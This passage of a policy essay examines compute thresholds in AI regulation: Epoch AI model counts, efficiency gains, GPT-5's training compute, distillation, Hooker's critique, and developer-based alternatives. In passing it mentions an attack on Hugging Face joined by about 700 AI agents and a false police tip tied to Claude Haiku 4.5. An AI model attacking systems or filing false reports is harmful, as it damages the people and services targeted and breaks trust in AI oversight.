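| By 2030 | No forecast | 235 | Epoch AI, forecast |

The forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch's conservative scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 61 in 2030, while its aggressive scenario gives about 80 and 528. Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models, and counts each large training run once, however many variants the developer later makes from it. A research model that a company never announces, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, would not be in the data.

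Even the June 2025 count relies heavily on estimates, because many developers no longer publish their figures. Epoch AI rates its estimates for only nine of the 33 models as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch puts at 6 × 10^25 could therefore easily have taken 2.7 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26, and the second figure is above the threshold in California's law.

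These numbers look more manageable when counted by company. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator would mostly hear from the same few companies, though about many more models. The larger problem is that, with a fixed threshold, most reports will eventually concern ordinary models. In its median scenario, Epoch AI expects only 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

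### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ r^t

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. After two years it needs

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is only just above the EU threshold. Nobody knows the true rate well. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and the choice matters a lot:

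| Yearly fall | Needed after two years | Needed after three years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Under the American laws, the margin disappears immediately. If the compute needed for this capability falls threefold each year, a developer reproducing it a year later would need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the California threshold.

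Chips also get cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year according to the *Science* article. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of the capability in two years from $70 million to about $4 million, an amount many startups could afford. Reviewing its 2025 findings, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year.

Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual technical progress rather than evasion, and that regulators can adjust the threshold. Transformer adds that thresholds are meant to show where a dangerous capability *first* appears. The first company to reach it will probably need a very large training run, and the government will hear about that run. This is a good argument for requiring advance notice of large runs, but a weaker one for tying incident reports to compute, since the tenth model with a dangerous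 capability can do as much damage as the first.

### GPT-5 and the shift away from larger training runs

The defence also assumes that the most capable models are the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI's 2025 flagship, GPT-5, probably broke this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept to its earlier trend.

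OpenAI saved compute by changing how it divided training between two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning). Until about September 2024, pre-training most language models took a hundred times more compute than post-training them. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, then made post-training far more productive. Using rough costs for a model like GPT-4.5, Epoch illustrates how a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same overall performance with about a ninth of the total training compute.

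Without OpenAI's own records, it is hard to say whether either model was above or below 10^26 operations. Epoch's June 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would leave both below. But at Heim and Koessler's price, $200 million buys almost 3 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up much of the total. After that, better models would again need larger training runs, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, training compute would become a somewhat better proxy again, provided the law counts post-training. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, since post-training usually added about 1% more compute. That advice is now outdated, and the EU and California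 were probably right to count both.

### Inference, distillation and disputes over counting

Training compute doesn't include inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses to produce answers. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when given more time to think, and a user can run many copies at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the training compute of their models would have been the same if only one agent had taken part. Heim and Koessler's partial answer is a safety margin, with a regulator who is worried about later improvements setting the threshold about ten times lower.

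Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. The student can be nearly as capable with far less compute, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, including o3-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Yet *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU can still classify such a model by other means, including benchmarks.

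How much visibility a government loses through distillation depends on who trained the larger model. If the same company trained both models, it should already have reported the larger one, and the government at least knows whom to ask about the smaller one. A company that distils someone else's model may have nothing to report. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also have nothing to report, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

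Ball and Ramakrishnan also list disputes over what to count. One is whether repeated operations count twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Another is whether a new model is covered if it uses a more efficient design invented by a model above the threshold. The Commission has answered some of these questions for the EU, but each US state could answer them differently, and companies close to a threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps them below it.

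### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds predates most of these events. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere used her essay in its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, to make similar recommendations to governments.

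She made three main arguments. First, better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Second, researchers were bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Third, the thresholds covered almost none of the models people were using, even though those models were already causing harm.

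Heim and Koessler answered that she had raised relevant challenges but misjudged what the thresholds were for. The thresholds serve as a first filter, which doesn't have to measure risk accurately if closer examination follows. Her point about prediction is also an argument for reporting, because a government that can't foresee what a larger model will do has more reason to want early notice of it. Her examples also compare parameters, not compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of training text (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes about as much compute.

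Hooker was mostly right about the direction of change, though. Transformer argued in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and GPT-5 probably ended that pattern within a year. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but it came faster, at least for a while.

### Capability thresholds

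If capabilities are what matter, a law could name them directly, as Representative Moran's bill would.

The main drawback of dropping the compute filter is the testing it would require. Transformer argues that every new model would have to be tested for dangerous capabilities, which would mean thousands of evaluations, mostly of models that plainly don't have them. Large companies could afford this much more easily than startups. The results would also come too late to give advance notice of a training run.

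Ball and Ramakrishnan add what is probably the most serious objection, that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings it under the law. Governments currently rely on developers to look, so a badly designed trigger could leave governments knowing less than before. A capability test therefore works better as a second stage, for companies that the law already covers on other grounds.

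### Thresholds on the developer

In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

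Under such a law, the amount of compute used to train each model doesn't matter. The law could require a covered company to report regularly on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using, including small models and systems it never releases. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Research spending also reflects more of a developer's work than the training compute of a single model does. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

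The false police tip illustrates the difference. If the trigger were based on the developer, it would no longer matter whether Claude Haiku 4.5 is large enough to count as a frontier model.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and few firms can claim to be at the frontier. They worry more about missing smaller developers once dangerous capabilities spread, and say they have no very good answer. Smaller developers could be missed quite early. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a lean company could train a model above the California threshold while spending far less than $1 billion.

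Legislators can also combine compute and revenue thresholds. California and New York do this for their strictest duties, but a company must meet both conditions, so one that falls short of either is exempt from those duties. A law that applied to developers meeting *either* condition, and covered all of their models, would miss much less. It would also cover more companies, some of them small.

### Changing the number over time

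The remaining option is to keep compute as the trigger and update the threshold, but there are good arguments for both lowering and raising it. Heim and Koessler would lower it as training becomes more efficient, to keep covering the same capabilities. They would raise it if models above it turned out to be safe, or if it began to burden small developers.

These aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year (Heim and Koessler's figure for the recent trend), and efficiency improves threefold a year. After two years, a regulator following the frontier would set the threshold at 1.6 × 10^26, while one following a fixed capability would set it at 1.1 × 10^24, which is 144 times lower. The first regulator would receive a few reports about the newest models, and the second would need staff to handle reports on a very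 large number of ordinary ones. Following the frontier makes more sense if the goal is advance notice of new capabilities.

Hooker proposed updating the threshold automatically by setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would avoid a political fight over every revision. However, a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be in, say, the top 5% of that year's releases, so the threshold would have to be based on the previous year's figures. Setting it would also require those figures for every large model, and Epoch, which works from benchmark scores and press statements, does not have them. Developers would probably have to report models somewhat below the threshold for the regulator to know where to set it.
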